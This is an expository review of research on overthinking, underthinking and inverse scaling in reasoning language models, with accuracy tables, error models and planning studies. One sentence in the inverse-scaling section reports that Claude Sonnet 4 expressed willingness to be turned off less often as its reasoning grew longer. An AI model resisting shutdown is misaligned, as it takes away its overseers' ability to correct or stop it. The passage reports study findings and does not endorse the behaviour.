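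A model that needs only the first step of its chain may have been able to solve the problem without any chain. Zhai and colleagues therefore also gave the shortened chains to another model, GPT-4o mini, which could do without only 31 to 60 percent of the steps. The gap was widest for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, where Qwen could do without 91 percent of the steps and GPT-4o mini without 31 percent. The 91 percent figure is the relevant one for saving tokens, but it does not mean that those steps had no bearing on the solution.

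In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) included chains that ended in a wrong answer, so they could look for harm as well as waste. They cut each chain after every step and found the first point where the model would have answered correctly. They called the text after that point verbose overthinking if the final answer was still right and harmful overthinking if it was wrong. Qwen3 got 55.8 percent of GPQA right with its full chains. In another 22.1 percent of cases, it had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one.

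In one example, the model was asked what would decrease in a food web if the gulls disappeared. It first gave the right answer, krill, then switched to herring, even though by its own explanation herring would increase. A judge model classified 4,842 harmful chains from tasks with images and attributed most of them to logical errors like this one or to misreadings of the image. Calculation errors were much less common.

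### Two measures of overthinking

A single answer at each cut can be right by luck. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced this problem by generating 16 answers at every cut, with cuts about 256 tokens apart. They used six open models and 963 questions, and sampled 16 chains per question from each model. For every chain they found k*, the earliest cut with the highest share of right answers, and defined

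$$\text{overthinking ratio} = 1-\frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)},\qquad \text{accuracy degradation} = P(k^*)-P(n)$$

Here L(k) is the number of reasoning tokens up to cut k, P(k) is the share of right answers at that cut, and n marks the end of the chain. Suppose that an 8,000-token chain gives 14 right answers out of 16 after 2,000 tokens, its best result, and 12 out of 16 at the end. The overthinking ratio is 75 percent, and the accuracy degradation is 12.5 percentage points. The averages over the six models were:

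| Benchmark | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 16.98 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

The benchmark with the most waste had the least harm. Most steps late in a chain changed nothing. Among the late steps that did change something, the ratio of losses to gains rose as the chain went on.

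Despite the evidence against the later part of a chain, the same measurements show that reasoning as a whole improved accuracy. When Guan and colleagues removed the whole chain, average accuracy was 36 percent, compared with 72 percent with the full chain. On AIME, accuracy without a chain was only 13 percent.

The overthinking ratio may also overstate how many tokens a user could save, because it counts only the tokens in the chain. After each cut, the model could still write an answer of up to 4,096 tokens, and the prompts for most of the benchmarks asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning that the cut removed may therefore have reappeared in the answer.

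### How much a better stopping point could gain

Both studies use the answer key to find the best stopping point, which a working system couldn't do. Even if it had the key, the measured gain would overstate what is possible, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to chance.

If a model has a 50 percent chance of a right answer at every point in a chain, further reasoning neither helps nor hurts. But with 20 cuts, roughly the number in a GPQA Diamond chain of average length, and 16 answers at each, the highest-scoring cut will have about 73 percent right on average. The measured accuracy degradation is then about 23 points, even though the model's chance of a right answer never fell. Random variation is much smaller on questions that a model nearly always gets right, which may partly explain why the measured harm is so small on MATH-500.

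Guan and colleagues found that the average accuracy degradation fell steadily from 11.07 points with 4 answers per cut to 9.03 with 16. It would probably fall further with more. Choosing the cut on one half of the answers and scoring it on the other half would remove the bias that comes from using the same answers for both.

The problem is worse in Caldarella and colleagues' analysis, which counts a chain as solved if the model gives the right answer at any point where the chain is cut. GPQA questions have four options, so five independent guesses would include the right one 76 percent of the time, and Qwen3's chains had about 125 steps. Successive answers in a chain are far from independent, but a model that wavers between options will often land on the right one without a good reason to prefer it.

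Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, but they found harmful overthinking more often on free-form questions (24 percent, compared with 11 percent). This suggests that luck is not the whole explanation. However, the two groups contain different questions, and the gap may arise because the models are less sure of their answers to the free-form ones.

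They also tried a rule that needs no answer key, which stopped the chain once the model's answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Waiting for five steps cut the average chain on the image tasks from 17.2 steps to 8.9 but lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent. Waiting for two lowered accuracy to 63.2 percent. An answer can stay the same for a few steps and still be wrong, and the rule then stops the model before it finds the mistake.

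Guan and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy that different kinds of stopping rule could reach if they always made the best choice. Full reasoning scored 72.3 percent. A rule that only switches reasoning on or off for each question could reach about 73 percent, one that sets a token limit for each question about 76, and one that picks a separate stopping point for every chain about 81. The 76 percent figure is less affected by luck, because each limit applies to all 16 chains for a question and so rests on 256 answers. It suggests a possible gain of about four points, but even this requires knowing the best limit for each question. The three published methods they tested, one for each kind of rule, all scored below these maximums.

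The possible savings are larger, since a perfectly chosen token limit for each question could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 35 percent of the token budget. For now, there is much stronger evidence that models waste tokens on single questions than that stopping earlier would produce many more right answers.

Nearly all of this work used small open models, because researchers need to see a model's chain of thought and insert text into it, and companies such as OpenAI hide theirs. The largest model in these experiments was DeepSeek-R1. In the measurements by Guan and colleagues, the harm was smaller for more capable models. Among three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, accuracy degradation fell from 13.4 points at 7 billion parameters to 8.9 at 32 billion. The most accurate of the six models measured, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had the lowest degradation, at 5.6 points.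 The leading commercial models may therefore lose fewer correct answers this way, but six models are too few to establish a trend.

### Underthinking

A chain of thought can also fail because the model abandons a good approach too soon, which *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls underthinking. On difficult math problems, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 switched approaches more often in their wrong answers than in their right ones, frequently with the word "alternatively", and dropped promising ones before working them out.

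One chain can show both overthinking and underthinking. It may run to 20,000 tokens without following any idea for more than a few hundred. Hassid and colleagues counted words that suggest a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively", in R1-32B's chains on the math competitions. Wrong chains averaged 352 of these words and right chains 95. The words appeared about every 63 tokens in wrong chains and every 117 in right ones. Wrong chains also had more of them in almost every comparison between chains of similar length, so length alone does not explain the difference.

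Lee and colleagues found more recent evidence of the same pattern by counting explicit changes of strategy, such as a statement that the current approach is wrong. These changes were more than four times as common in wrong chains as in right ones in every model they tested, and predicted failure better than any other sign of overthinking they measured. As with length, however, the switching may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. Trying another approach is reasonable when a model cannot solve a problem, and forcing it to persist with a hopeless one would not help.

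Because models can also underthink, brevity alone is a poor target. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) therefore scores models on easy and hard questions together. The combined score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the easy questions, discounted for unnecessary reasoning, and accuracy on the hard ones, so it is low if either part is low. With reasoning turned off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 97.4 percent of the easy questions and 32.1 percent of the hard ones right, for a combined score of 48.3. Reasoning does not always raise the combined score. Mistral's small reasoning model, Magistral, scored 11.2, while the company's comparable model without reasoning scored 16.6.

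Lee and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a bonus for short correct answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 60.5 to 58.5 percent, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to 61.8 percent. They attribute the drop to the model becoming less likely to recover after reaching a wrong intermediate answer. The bonus helped on another math benchmark, but made almost no difference on average across four benchmarks.

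## Inverse scaling: tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On ordinary benchmarks, longer reasoning wastes many tokens but seems to make fairly few correct answers wrong. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which it does more harm. The term inverse scaling first referred to tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, but here it means that accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer.

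The study covered nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers imposed a length on the Claude and open models by giving them a token budget, from zero to about 16,000, and telling them to use all of it. They ran the OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They also studied natural lengths by setting no budget, sampling five answers per question and ranking them from shortest to longest, much as Hassid and colleagues did. Imposed lengths give better evidence of whether length affects accuracy, because a model that chooses its own length may write more when it is already making mistakes.

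### Counting to two

In the simplest task, the prompt mentions two things, adds irrelevant information and asks how many things there are. The answer is always 2. In one question, the user has a board game and a video game. The prompt gives a 13 percent probability that the games are imported and a 61 percent probability about who gave them to the user. It also says a friend thinks the total is very unlikely to be above 38 and very likely to be even.

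With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4 wrote a short explanation and correctly answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it raised 2 as a possible answer early on, but then treated the exact percentages as a hint that the problem was harder. It searched for an even number below 38 that fitted them and found 26 (13 × 2). It returned to the plain reading once more before settling on 26. The correct answer also came with a few lines of working, so this example compares a short chain of thought with a long one.

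With little or no reasoning, all nine models were almost always right on questions with numerical distractors like these. As the imposed reasoning grew longer, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 85 to 90 percent. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did not fall at imposed lengths. But when no length was imposed and the question contained five distractors, it was right about 70 percent of the time with its shortest reasoning and only about 30 percent with its longest. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect at imposed lengths, and its accuracy fell only slightly when no length was imposed, perhaps partly because its reasoning was shorter on this task.

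In another version, the distractors were snippets of Python code. Opus 4 fell from near-perfect accuracy to about 80 percent as it was made to reason longer. The OpenAI models improved with longer reasoning but were still less accurate than Opus 4 after its decline. A drop in accuracy with longer reasoning is therefore a reason to lower a model's effort setting, but not necessarily to choose another model.

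When Gema and colleagues inserted remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the behavior of AI models as distractors, accuracy fell by about two points at most. Irrelevant text seems to do the most harm when it looks like part of a math or coding problem.

### Familiar problems

Some of the counting questions imitate famous paradoxes. One describes a room of people with a 50.7 percent chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. In their chains of thought, models recognized the birthday paradox and tried to apply its usual mathematics. Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as they were made to reason longer.

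OpenAI's o3 did better when the question contained more distractors. Gema and colleagues think the added text made the paradox harder to recognize, so o3 answered the question it was asked. They infer this indirectly, because OpenAI hides o3's reasoning. At natural lengths, o3's accuracy was about the same for short and long answers. Its errors therefore seem to come from mistaking the question for a different one, not from how long it reasons afterward.

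### Predicting grades

For a more realistic task, the researchers used survey data on 500 university students. The models had to predict each student's grade on a 0–10 scale, using gender, stress level and the hours spent on study, sleep, exercise, social life and extracurricular activities. Study time was the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to actual grades.

One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9. The student's actual grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In both chains of thought, it focused on the exercise and the lack of sleep, and it gave them more weight in the longer one. Across the whole set, as the budget grew, Opus 4's predictions followed study time less closely, though it was a sensible predictor, and followed sleep and stress more closely, which were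 plausible but worse predictors.

Examples largely solved the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model's predictions improved, and the length of the reasoning no longer made a clear difference for any model except o3-mini. The examples probably helped partly by showing how generously the university grades, which the original prompt did not reveal. But the lack of this information cannot explain the whole decline. Without examples, the correlation between the Claude models' predictions and the actual grades also fell as reasoning grew longer, and marking every student too harshly by the same amount would not lower a correlation.

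The examples have to be relevant. Gema and colleagues made an artificial version of the data in which groups of students followed different patterns. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points with examples from the right group and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from another group, and in the second case more reasoning did not reduce it. The models' main problem on this task was a lack of information that reasoning could not supply, so a mechanism that only regulated their planning would probably have helped less than the examples did.

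### Logic-grid puzzles

The last main task consisted of 200 puzzles about a row of five to eight people, each with a different hobby, sport, favorite drink and so on. The model has to combine dozens of clues to work out where one of the people stands. One clue might be that the person who likes fishing is immediately to the left of a certain football team's supporter.

When no reasoning length was set, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. In their shortest chains of thought, the models tended to work through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried many arrangements and repeatedly questioned earlier deductions. Even the shortest chain could be long, as in one puzzle with eight people, where it took 6,205 tokens and reached the correct answer.

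Imposing a reasoning budget gave a very different result. The three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall with larger budgets. The paper's summary of trends shows no clear decline for any model, although its text describes DeepSeek-R1 as getting worse. Gema and colleagues suggest that a budget may discourage aimless exploration. A simpler explanation is that early mistakes led to both the long chains and the wrong answers. But the chains written under a budget may have been too short to reduce accuracy, because Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 wrote longer ones without a budget.

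### Imposed and natural lengths compared

The paper's summary of trends shows a clear contrast between the two methods. The table below counts how many of the nine models clearly got worse or better with longer reasoning. A change counts as clear if it exceeds two percentage points of accuracy, or 0.05 grade points of error, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The remaining models had flat or noisy results.

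| Task | Imposed: fell | Imposed: rose | Natural: fell | Natural: rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total, out of 45 | 11 | 11 | 21 | 0 |

Longer reasoning raised performance as often as it lowered it when researchers set the length. At the lengths the models produced naturally, longer reasoning went with lower performance in almost half the cases and never with clearly higher performance. Much of this decline may therefore come from models reasoning longer on questions they were already likely to get wrong.

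The best evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy comes from the counting tasks, where all three Claude models became less accurate when made to reason for longer. The instruction to use every token may have contributed by suggesting that a question was harder than it looked. It cannot be the only cause, because when Gema and colleagues told models that they did not need to use the whole budget, the Claude models still became less accurate on the numerical distractors as the budget grew.

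These tasks show that inverse scaling can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers designed them to produce it. Accuracy did not fall with longer reasoning when they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on three sets of school arithmetic problems, or on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant details to such problems. The models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these sets, fewer than on the counting questions with numerical distractors, so they may not have reasoned long enough to go wrong. Longer reasoning mostly helped the same three models or made no difference on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

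The study also asked models whether they would accept being turned off. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed willingness in 60 percent of its answers, but this fell to 47 percent as its reasoning grew longer. Most of the models and safety tests showed no clear trend.

### Evidence since 2025

No one appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on models released in 2026. Newer models may do better, particularly if they skip reasoning on easy questions, as Anthropic says its current models can. So the size of the accuracy declines measured in 2025 is not a reliable guide to how today's models behave.

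*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) is the closest thing to a retest on 2025 models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers added random documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading passages to 11 existing benchmarks. The misleading passages, which a language model wrote to resemble each question, usually lowered scores the most. They cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 percent on a set of questions that require facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 percent on AIME 2025.

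Longer answers were less accurate when the prompt contained distractors, but results were mixed when it did not. Models also used more tokens and made more mistakes when a distractor was more similar to the question, though longer distractors did not lead to longer answers. Lee, Jo and colleagues conclude that more reasoning often worsens performance when distractors are present, but their evidence does not quite show this, because a confusing passage could cause both the extra tokens and the wrong answer. The results do suggest that the distraction seen in the counting questions also occurs on established benchmarks, which matters for agents because their search tools often return irrelevant text.

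### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning also hurts language models on six such tasks. It lowered accuracy sharply on three. In the largest drop, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 points lower than the company's GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. On the other three, reasoning sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference.

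The 36.3-point gap is much larger than Opus 4's decline on the counting questions, but it is between two models that differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so reasoning may not account for all of it. It also does not show what happens when a model that already reasons does so for longer. The study is more useful for predicting where reasoning might fail. Liu, Geng and colleagues expected trouble on these tasks based on human psychology, and the prediction held clearly for half of them, though they caution that the parallel between models and people is imperfect.

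### Following instructions

Reasoning can also make a model worse at doing what the user asked. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or no commas. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the scores of 13 of them. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, met 75.2 percent of the requirements without this reasoning and 59.0 percent with it.

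The researchers read the answers whose scores had changed. Reasoning helped with strict formats and with unusual demands on wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple requirement, or added a helpful explanation that broke one, such as an English comment in an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language. Internal measurements also showed that the models paid less attention to the words stating the requirements when they answered after reasoning.

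The effect was much smaller in models trained to reason. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in reasoning lowered its IFEval score from 90.6 to 90.2 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 percent, compared with 85.2 for DeepSeek-V3, a comparable model without such training. On a second benchmark with more complex instructions, the differences were below one point. The large losses therefore come mainly from prompting ordinary models to reason, which is no longer the usual way to build reasoning into a model.

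*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested reasoning models on math problems with added user requirements, and found that longer chains of thought and training for reasoning often made models less likely to comply. A model can thus get better at solving a problem while getting worse at presenting the solution as requested, and a benchmark that checks only the final number would miss the decline.

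*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, follow instructions about the language, format or length of their chains of thought. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25 percent of cases, and compliance fell further on harder tasks. Prompt instructions are therefore an unreliable way to control how much these models plan or in what form.

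## Why a longer chain need not be a better plan

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy for several reasons, which call for different remedies. A chain with more steps has more places to go wrong. An agent may write at length about what to do next without comparing where the options lead. It may also use tokens guessing what a file contains when it could open the file.

### More steps, more chances to slip

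Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, use a simple formula to explain why accuracy can rise and then fall as a chain gets longer. A problem contains T operations, such as additions, and the model spreads them over N steps. At each step it has to pick out the right sub-problem and then solve it. The risk of picking the wrong one, σ, grows with T, because a long problem is harder to keep track of. The risk of solving it wrongly, E, shrinks as N grows, because each step then contains fewer operations. The final answer is right only if every step is right:

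$$A(N) = \alpha\,[(1-E)(1-\sigma)]^N$$

Here α is a constant that does not depend on N. In the simplest version, E = T/(NM) and σ = T/C, where M measures how many operations the model can handle in one step and C how large a problem its training has prepared it for. Suppose that T/M is 0.5, σ is 0.02 and α is 1:

$$A(N) = \left[\left(1-\frac{0.5}{N}\right)(0.98)\right]^N$$

| Steps | Solves every sub-problem correctly | Picks every sub-problem correctly | Right answer |
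|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 98.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 94.1% | 54.5% |
| 8 | 59.7% | 85.1% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 66.8% | 40.2% |

Splitting the problem up helps at first, but the returns diminish quickly. The model's chance of solving every sub-problem correctly never rises above 60.7 percent, however many steps it takes, while its chance of choosing every sub-problem correctly keeps falling. Without the 2 percent risk of choosing the wrong sub-problem at each step, extra steps would never lower accuracy.

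Setting the derivative of log A(N) to zero gives the best number of steps:

$$N^* = \frac{T}{M}\cdot\frac{v}{v-1},\qquad v-\ln v = 1-\ln(1-\sigma),\quad v>1$$

In the example, v is about 1.21 and N* about 2.8, so three steps are best. If the problem is twice as long, T/M becomes 1, σ becomes 0.04, and four steps are best. If instead the model can handle twice as many operations per step, one step and two steps do equally well, at 73.5 percent. The best chain length therefore increases with the difficulty of the problem and decreases with the capability of the model.

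To test this, Wu, Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 networks on long sums and controlled how many additions each step contained. On sums with 24 additions, one network got 96 percent right in 5 steps, 89 percent in 12 and 68 percent in 24. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, it shifted toward 5-step solutions. The best number of steps also rose with the number of additions and was lower for networks with more layers, as the formula predicts.

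Evidence from ordinary language models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Qwen2.5 models wrote 60 solutions of widely varying length for each of 30 hard competition problems. The best length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model was up to 40 points more accurate at its best length than at its longest. But picking the best length after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage, just as picking the best stopping point does.

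*When More is Less* also proves that reinforcement learning settles on the best length, which seems to conflict with the training runs in which reasoning kept growing. The proof assumes that the model chooses among a few fixed lengths and is rewarded only for right answers. It leaves out GRPO's division by answer length and the spread of habits from hard questions to easy ones, so both findings can be true.

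The formula's main weakness is that it makes every mistake fatal. A model that notices a wrong sum and redoes it can gain from extra steps, and Wang and Reid did find more checking in longer chains that beat shorter ones. The University of Illinois iSchool's *When More Reasoning is Actually Less* (2025) describes a model by Jin and colleagues that allows for recovery:

$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

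Here e is the error in the LLM's belief about the answer after step k, and ε is random noise. The weight γ measures how strongly the step changes the belief, and α, which is unrelated to the constant above, measures how well the step addresses the problem. A useful step shrinks the old error and adds noise. If γ and α are the same at every step, the expected squared error levels off and never rises again. The best length that Jin and colleagues derive therefore depends on these quantities varying from step to step. Once a model can correct itself, longer reasoning may stop helping without making the answer worse.

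Jin and colleagues also sorted more than 100 failed chains by cause, from tasks in which models had to infer the hidden rules of card, dice and board games. Over 80 percent failed because the model solved a sub-problem wrongly, most often by doing arithmetic where none was needed. Fewer than 8 percent failed at the final stage, when the model stops and sums up its answer. On such tasks, better control over when to stop would prevent only a small share of mistakes.

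### Does attention wear out?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, place the trouble inside the network. An LLM draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. They argue that as a chain grows, attention spreads over more text and the model recovers the current state of the problem less precisely. Later steps are then riskier than earlier ones, even if they are no harder:

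$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}},\qquad P(m\text{ steps without error}) \le \exp\left(-m\epsilon_0-\frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

The risk of an error at each step starts near ε₀ and rises linearly with the step number d, at a rate set by γ/L_eff. With the values fitted for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the risk is 2.1 percent at the first step and 5 percent at the thirtieth. The chance of completing 30 steps without an error is then at most 34 percent, compared with about 55 percent if the risk stayed at 2 percent.

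Their main test is a puzzle in which the model has to rearrange a row of 8 to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbors. They gave it to twelve models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, the results were:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Free chain of thought | 17 to 42% right |
| Model told the minimum number of swaps | 3.6 to 6.9 points better |
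| Model encouraged to reason longer | 0.6 to 1.2 points better |
| Model trained on the shortest solutions (Llama 8B only) | 0.9 points better |
| Model given a search program | 76 to 94% right |

Guo, Wu and Yiu use these results to test their explanation against the alternative that models simply prefer the wrong length. They reason that if preference were the problem, training on solutions of the right length should add at least 5 points and encouragement should add more than 10. Both fell well short of those figures.

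This is a weak test of *When More is Less*. The researchers set the thresholds themselves and acknowledge that the earlier paper makes no such numerical predictions. *When More is Less* attributes failures to mistakes within steps, not to preferences, so it gives no reason to expect that encouraging longer chains would help a model already past its best length. The training test is weak too, because its solutions used the fewest possible swaps, which need not be the length at which a model is most accurate. In the sums experiment, where the training data did use the most accurate lengths, a six-layer network outperformed a nine-layer one trained on mixed lengths. The 5,000 examples may also have been too few to teach an 8-billion-parameter model the puzzle.

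The shape of the decline also doesn't show which explanation is correct. Accuracy fell faster with depth than a constant error rate would allow, which Guo, Wu and Yiu take as support for their account. But they compared puzzles of different depths, not early and late steps in the same chain. In *When More is Less*, the risk σ also grows with the size of the problem. If a model takes one step per operation, the paper's formula gives an accuracy of roughly exp(−T/M − T²/C), which also falls faster than a constant error rate would allow. Comparing error rates at steps 5 and 25 of the same puzzles would be more informative.

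The direct evidence about attention is suggestive at best. In five open models, accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out, with correlations of about −0.7, but both change with depth, which could explain the correlation. The researchers calculate that the measured spreading explains only about 11 percent of the rise in error that their formula requires. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to key tokens, which they did not measure separately. They conclude that hard sub-problems and fading attention probably both contribute.

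Under either explanation, a model should leave exact bookkeeping to a program when it can. The test probably overstates the benefit, because the program solved the whole puzzle and the model only had to pass the solution along.

### A plan that never compares outcomes

A chain without a single false statement can still be a poor plan. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning tends to pick whichever action looks best at the moment, and that planning is something else. They describe a reasoning agent as a greedy policy:

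$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat{u}(s,a)$$

The agent gives each action a in state s a score û and takes the action with the highest score. The score need not reflect anything that happens later. From this, they prove three results:

1. A greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly. If it scores action a above action b, there is an environment in which a leads to a dead end and b to a reward of any size.
2. Keeping several options open does not solve the problem. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial paths, those with the highest total scores. If enough bad first actions score above the right one, the search drops the right one before any reward appears.
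3. In some environments where every greedy agent earns nothing, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often such environments occur. A similar construction also makes lookahead fail, by placing the reward just beyond the point where the agent stops looking. A bigger limitation is that the greedy policy may not describe real chains of thought. An LLM can look ahead by writing that one search would leave only one more to do while another would leave two, as in the opera house example. The proofs apply only to agents that don't look ahead in this way.

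The experiments used knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Suppose an agent has to find the country where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. At the building's entry, the link to its country looks relevant but leads to Australia. The link to its architect leads to Jørn Utzon, then to Copenhagen and Denmark. Wang and colleagues call a first step like the one to Australia a myopic trap. They gave agents parts of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain failures.

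The researchers compared greedy choice, beam search, shallow lookahead and their own method, FLARE. FLARE has an LLM propose a few actions, simulates up to three steps ahead, and runs more simulations on actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. An LLM then scores the simulated paths relative to one another, and each path's score counts toward its first action. The agent takes only the best first action and plans again from the new state, although replanning too often has its own drawbacks.

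The accuracy figures below are averages over four models and two agent designs on CWQ, a set of questions that take several links to answer. The other columns combine several question sets.

| Method | Fell into a first-step trap | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Accuracy on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
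| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The best evidence that the first step matters comes from an intervention by Wang and colleagues. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced the first step to be correct, and every method failed when they forced the agent into a trap. Beam search was more accurate than greedy choice despite falling into traps more often, so traps do not fully explain the differences in accuracy.

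In this comparison, extra tokens helped when they were used to compare promising futures. Greedy agents gained almost nothing from a larger token budget, while FLARE kept improving. In a separate test, FLARE needed 21,000 tokens to reach a given accuracy when it limited which actions it considered, and 61,000 without that limit.

In these tests, FLARE could simulate its moves on the actual graph, an advantage many agents lack. An agent on the open web has to predict what a page will contain, and a wrong prediction can make a bad action look good. The models were versions of Llama and GPT-4o, whose developers did not train them to reason at length before acting.

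A test in the household game ALFWorld weakens the case for a separate planner. ReAct succeeded in 61.3 percent of games, and ReAct with FLARE in 77.8 percent. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before it acts reached 77.4 percent without any search procedure, and a version of ReAct with tree search but no replanning reached 73.5 percent. Wang and colleagues say the trained agent partly looks ahead. If they are right, looking ahead matters, but training can teach a model to do at least some of it in ordinary text.

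### What a model knows before it writes

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for plans in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. They trained a small add-on network to predict the final answer from these activations at each point in the chain. In one of their 12 tasks, the model had to decide whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The network's predictions were no better than guesses until the model had counted the last digit, then became more than 90 percent accurate. On easier tasks, the activations contained a rough hint of the answer early on.

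Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly plan one step at a time. The counting result alone does not show this, since a person can plan to count every digit without knowing the total. Better evidence is that the activations were also poor predictors of what the model would write more than a few tokens later, and unreliable predictors of how long its reasoning would be.

Written reasoning can reach much further ahead than silent reasoning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models graphs with several equally long branches and asked for the first node on the branch that leads to a target. A model can find it only by tracing the whole branch. GPT-4o could learn to look at most five steps ahead without writing anything first. GPT-5.4, which they could prompt with examples but not train, did better than chance up to seven steps. But a model trained to write out the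 path backward from the target solved graphs that needed 20 steps, the most they tested, after only 20 training updates.

This is a point in favor of chains of thought, because the text let the model do lookahead that it could not do without writing. But the text helped by recording the path, a procedure the researchers had taught the model.

Text that only accompanies the actions may contribute much less. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, the published version of the 2024 critique of ReAct, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) varied the thoughts in the worked examples that ReAct agents imitate. Performance in ALFWorld and WebShop stayed about the same when they replaced useful thoughts with a generic reminder to take a deep breath and work step by step. Agents did better when all the guidance came in one block at the start instead of between actions. But performance collapsed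 when the examples came from a slightly different task, such as moving one object when the test involved two.

### The puzzle dispute of 2025

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, is the best-known critique of planning in reasoning models, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and other models on four puzzles of adjustable size. On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but both kinds of model failed completely on large ones. Near the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, even though they had plenty left.

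Part of this result came from the design of the tests. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the study counted these cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at about 10 tokens per move, the full list would be five times the models' output limit. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

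Output limits don't explain all of the failures, though. Most models failed on puzzles with fewer than nine disks, for which the full list of moves easily fits within the limit. Lawsen suggests that the models cut long answers short, and quotes one model's output to that effect. Writing the program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model may reproduce it without being able to carry out the moves reliably.

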